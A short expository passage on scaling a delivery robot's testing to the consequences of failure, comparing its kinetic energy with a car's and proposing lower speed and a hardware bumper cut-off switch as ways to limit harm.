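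The amount of testing needed depends on what a failure would do. The European Commission and NASA both tie the effort to the consequences of failure and to how much a decision relies on the simulation. At full speed, the delivery robot has 34 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 20 metres a second has 300,000. A collision rate that would be intolerable for the car may be acceptable for the robot if a collision usually means a bumped shin. But a robot that knocks over a frail pedestrian or blocks a wheelchair can do serious harm at walking pace.

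Reducing the harm a failure causes can be easier than proving that failures are rare. At half its top speed, the robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy and stops in a quarter of the distance. A bumper switch that cuts power to the motors, whatever the evolved controller commands, would limit how hard the robot can keep pushing. Engineers can test such a switch by pressing it 300 times in an afternoon.
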